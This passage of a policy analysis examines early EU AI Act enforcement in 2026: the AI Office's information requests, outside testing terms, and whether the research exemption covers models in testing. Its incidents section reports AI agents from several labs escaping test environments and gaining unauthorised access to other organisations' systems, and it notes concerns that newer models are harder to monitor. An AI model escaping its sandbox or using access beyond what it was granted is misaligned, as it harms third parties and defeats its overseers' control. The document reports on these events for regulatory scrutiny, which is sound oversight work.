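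A leadership reshuffle may also have contributed to the change at Meta. The index's reviewers noticed a shift in the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the reshuffle. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, Meta also had a more capable model and faced a new Californian law and an approaching European deadline. It has published nothing that would let readers separate the effects of these four factors.

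### Documentation, terms and amount

The EU rules most probably had their largest effect on documentation. Without them, no company would have sent a Safety and Security Framework or a Model Report to the AI Office, because the Office and those documents exist only under EU law. Anthropic's compliance framework and OpenAI's account of how it follows the Code are also at least partly responses to the EU rules. It is less certain that companies described anything in these documents that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The frameworks became more detailed as American and European deadlines approached at the same time, so California's rules deserve a good share of the credit for what the public can read.

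Outside the big laboratories, much of the documentation that the Act prompted contained little information. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 English-language documentation pages that mention the Act on Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and applications. Of these, 1,128 (81%) mention it mostly through short statements about compliance or responsibility, which typically specify who must comply but not how. Some publishers may comply without naming the Act, so the count does not measure compliance.

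The EU rules have plausibly had a small effect on the terms of testing so far. Google's outside testing now covers the Code's four risks, and Google does not keep testers' data, a practice requested in the Code but not in the American laws. But access periods did not move towards the Code's example of 20 business days, and OpenAI still controlled what testers could publish about their work before release. In January 2026, five months after the duties began, Brundage and colleagues found that developers could still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information.

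There is little sign that the rules increased the amount of outside testing before June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would very likely have hired testers anyway, while xAI and Mistral signed the chapter but named no outside testers for their latest flagships. Meta did much more outside testing than before. Article 55 may have contributed to that increase, but at least three other explanations fit equally well. This is also the judgement that new evidence could most easily change. Companies worried about fines had the most reason to act in June and July 2026, after the index had stopped collecting evidence, and any extra testing they commissioned then may appear only in reports to the AI Office.

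## What the first months of enforcement showed

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had put formal questions to dozens of companies. It had not announced any formal investigations of model providers, compulsory evaluations or fines. The questions, and the incidents behind some of them, are the best available check on how companies used the year before enforcement.

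### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Some reports give 26 August or 1 September, but those are the days the Commission spoke about requests it had already sent. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that the requests went out that week. The same day, a spokesman said there were more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September, the date given in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

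Many of these companies may never have been asked about outside testing. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety. It did not name the companies in the second group or say how many there were. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Regnier, who also described two strands.

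The security strand covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the strand also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

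The two questions about outsiders closely match what the Code already requires in a Model Report, so a signatory with a complete report should have had its answers ready. The Office seems to have written mainly to companies that had told it less. Virkkunen said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen cites a report that most recipients were not yet in informal talks with the Office.

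A company that had not signed the Code could still answer that it used no outside evaluators, because being asked about them does not make them compulsory under Article 55.

According to Mätzler, the requests were based on the assumption that providers had spent the year checking whether their models counted as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, drafting documentation and appointing an EU representative, and that they had signed the Code or were complying with "its three chapters another way". If the AI Office does expect non-signatories to follow the Code's chapters, Meta's complaint about the Code becomes more serious, but one lawyer's summary is weak evidence that it does.

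The copyright strand suggests that some companies had done very little. Virkkunen told Euractiv that this strand went to developers that had not published the form summarising their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The law had required that summary for new models since August 2025. Some of the companies may have had only older models, which have a 2027 deadline, but that would not explain why any of them left the Office's questions unanswered.

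### What a simple request means

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Other EU laws use the same phrase, including the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Under that law, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by binding decision. It can fine the company for a misleading reply in either case, but it can fine the company for not replying only after a binding decision.

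Microsoft went through both stages in 2024. The Commission sent it a request on 14 March about the risks of generative AI in its search engine, Bing, and a binding request on 17 May with a ten-day deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

The AI Act is less clear. Article 91 mentions only a "request", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that a company can be fined just for refusing a request. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. The Office probably used the word "simple" because it intends to follow this procedure, though Article 91 does not require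 it to.

If a company does reply to the first letter, the Commission can fine it, up to the usual maximum, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, without giving it such a second chance. The rule on incomplete answers could matter a good deal for outside testing. A developer may omit from a system card how few days its testers had, but it risks a fine if it omits this when the Commission asks about evaluators' access.

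The Office has also opened three new channels that help it check what companies tell it: a complaint tool, a channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential whistleblower tool, reportedly open to people who work with AI providers. An engineer who knows that a test environment was insecure can now tell the regulator directly.

### The incidents and who knew about them

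In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Brando Benifei had complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official did not say how long before, and did not rule out a more formal response. Both accounts can be true, because the AI Office may have received a confidential notice while Benifei and other members of the European Parliament read about the case online.

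The reply looked weaker in September. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had admitted OpenAI never submitted a required report about a May incident involving RubyGems, a software package distribution service. Google disclosed a case of its own the same month.

| Company and incident | How the public learned of it | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
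| OpenAI, RubyGems | Researchers described it on 11 September | None, as the Commission acknowledged |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | OpenAI informed the Commission before disclosure, according to the official |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in July | Anthropic informed the Commission before disclosure, according to the official |
| OpenAI, a wiki in Graz, Austria | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Submitted, on a date the Commission would not give |
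| Google, three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September | Not public |

The missing date in the Graz case matters because providers must report serious incidents promptly. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

RubyGems may be the easiest of these cases for the Commission to punish on timing. The incident was over before August, so a fine for allowing it would raise the doubts about penalising conduct from before the Commission's powers began. But no report had been filed when those powers took effect, so the failure to report continued after fines became possible. The Commission would still have to show that the reporting duty covers a model in testing.

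### From questions to a possible investigation

On 11 September, Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The access was apparently voluntary, and there is no sign that the Commission used its power to order an evaluation.

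The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI that helps build its own successors, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its experts worried that leading laboratories had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

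Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether either company had received one of the August letters.

By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies for still more detail (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

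On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission did not confirm this. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach, and the companies could still respond before any fine.

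If the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it may want help from the scientific panel. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests, but the Commission would have to scrutinise those ties before asking either of them to help evaluate an OpenAI model.

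### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent had entered service because it escaped from a test.

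Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain but sees the same difficulty. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

The Commission has given two answers. In September, it told Soares that providers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. In October, an anonymous official was more cautious, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

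The virus comparison gives a reason to regulate such tests, but it does not show that this Act regulates them. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a model is on the market, and breaking into a company that serves Europeans probably does not put it there. The Commission could argue that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, so it does not fit an accidental escape well.

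The Commission's September argument has more support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Providers can also have to notify the Commission while a model is in training, so lawmakers evidently expected some duties to apply before launch. Scannell's reading would allow a company to run a very dangerous model internally for months with no EU duty to assess it.

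The Commission might avoid the dispute by relying on its rule that all versions from one pre-training run are a single model. If a model that escaped came from the same run as one already on sale, the Commission would consider it already on the market, and the exemption for pre-market testing would not apply. The companies would know whether the two models shared a run, and the Commission can ask them. But the rule comes from the Commission's guidelines, which a court need not follow.

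Even if the exemption applies, the companies still face legal risk. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with other EU law. Bot Mutiny summarises news reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI in the United States under California's computer crime law, in a case OpenAI considers meritless. It also summarises reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October.

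### What a year of dialogue had missed

The European Commission had presented its technical compliance dialogues as a way to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and were in close contact with the AI Office. Yet in October the Office found their voluntary documents inadequate, and in November it was still asking how many incidents had occurred. It should not have needed to ask after more than a year of duties and talks.

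The talks may have achieved things that outsiders cannot see. The Office may have warned one of the companies about its test environments without the power to insist. The companies also told it about two of the incidents before the public knew. But the RubyGems incident shows the limits of supervision that relies on companies to volunteer information. OpenAI did not report it, and the public learned of it from researchers. In November, an open letter by the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU, according to Uuk, to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their evaluation results.

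Outside testing gave somewhat better warning. After an assessment in early 2026, METR had warned that companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But the Code did not require that assessment, and most outside testing before release checked whether a model could help with a cyberattack or would deceive its users. The subjects that the 2026 AI Safety Index listed for the flagship models did not include the security of the developer's own test environment, so a company could pay for excellent outside tests of its model without learning whether its own tests were safe to run.

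OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's disclosures all concerned problems that began while models were being tested, which poses a difficulty for rules that call for more testing. The versions with the fewest safety measures are often the most useful to evaluators, but they may also do the most damage if they get out. This doesn't justify less testing, but it makes the testing environment part of the risk, whether it belongs to the developer or to an outside evaluator.

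### Before release

The incidents support the criticism that the Code focuses too much on release. A company can use a model internally for months before the Code requires any outsider to test it. The events of the summer considerably strengthen METR's case for regular assessments of whole companies.

The Code addresses the period before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised under it to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. For internal testing, though, the companies do most of this checking themselves.

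The Commission's strongest remedies also work better on released models, since recalling a model that isn't on the market achieves nothing. Pandit pointed out that a provider can shut down one model and continue with another. He wanted regulators to clarify what safeguards they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Whether the Commission could impose such a limit on an unreleased model depends on how the dispute about the research exemption ends.
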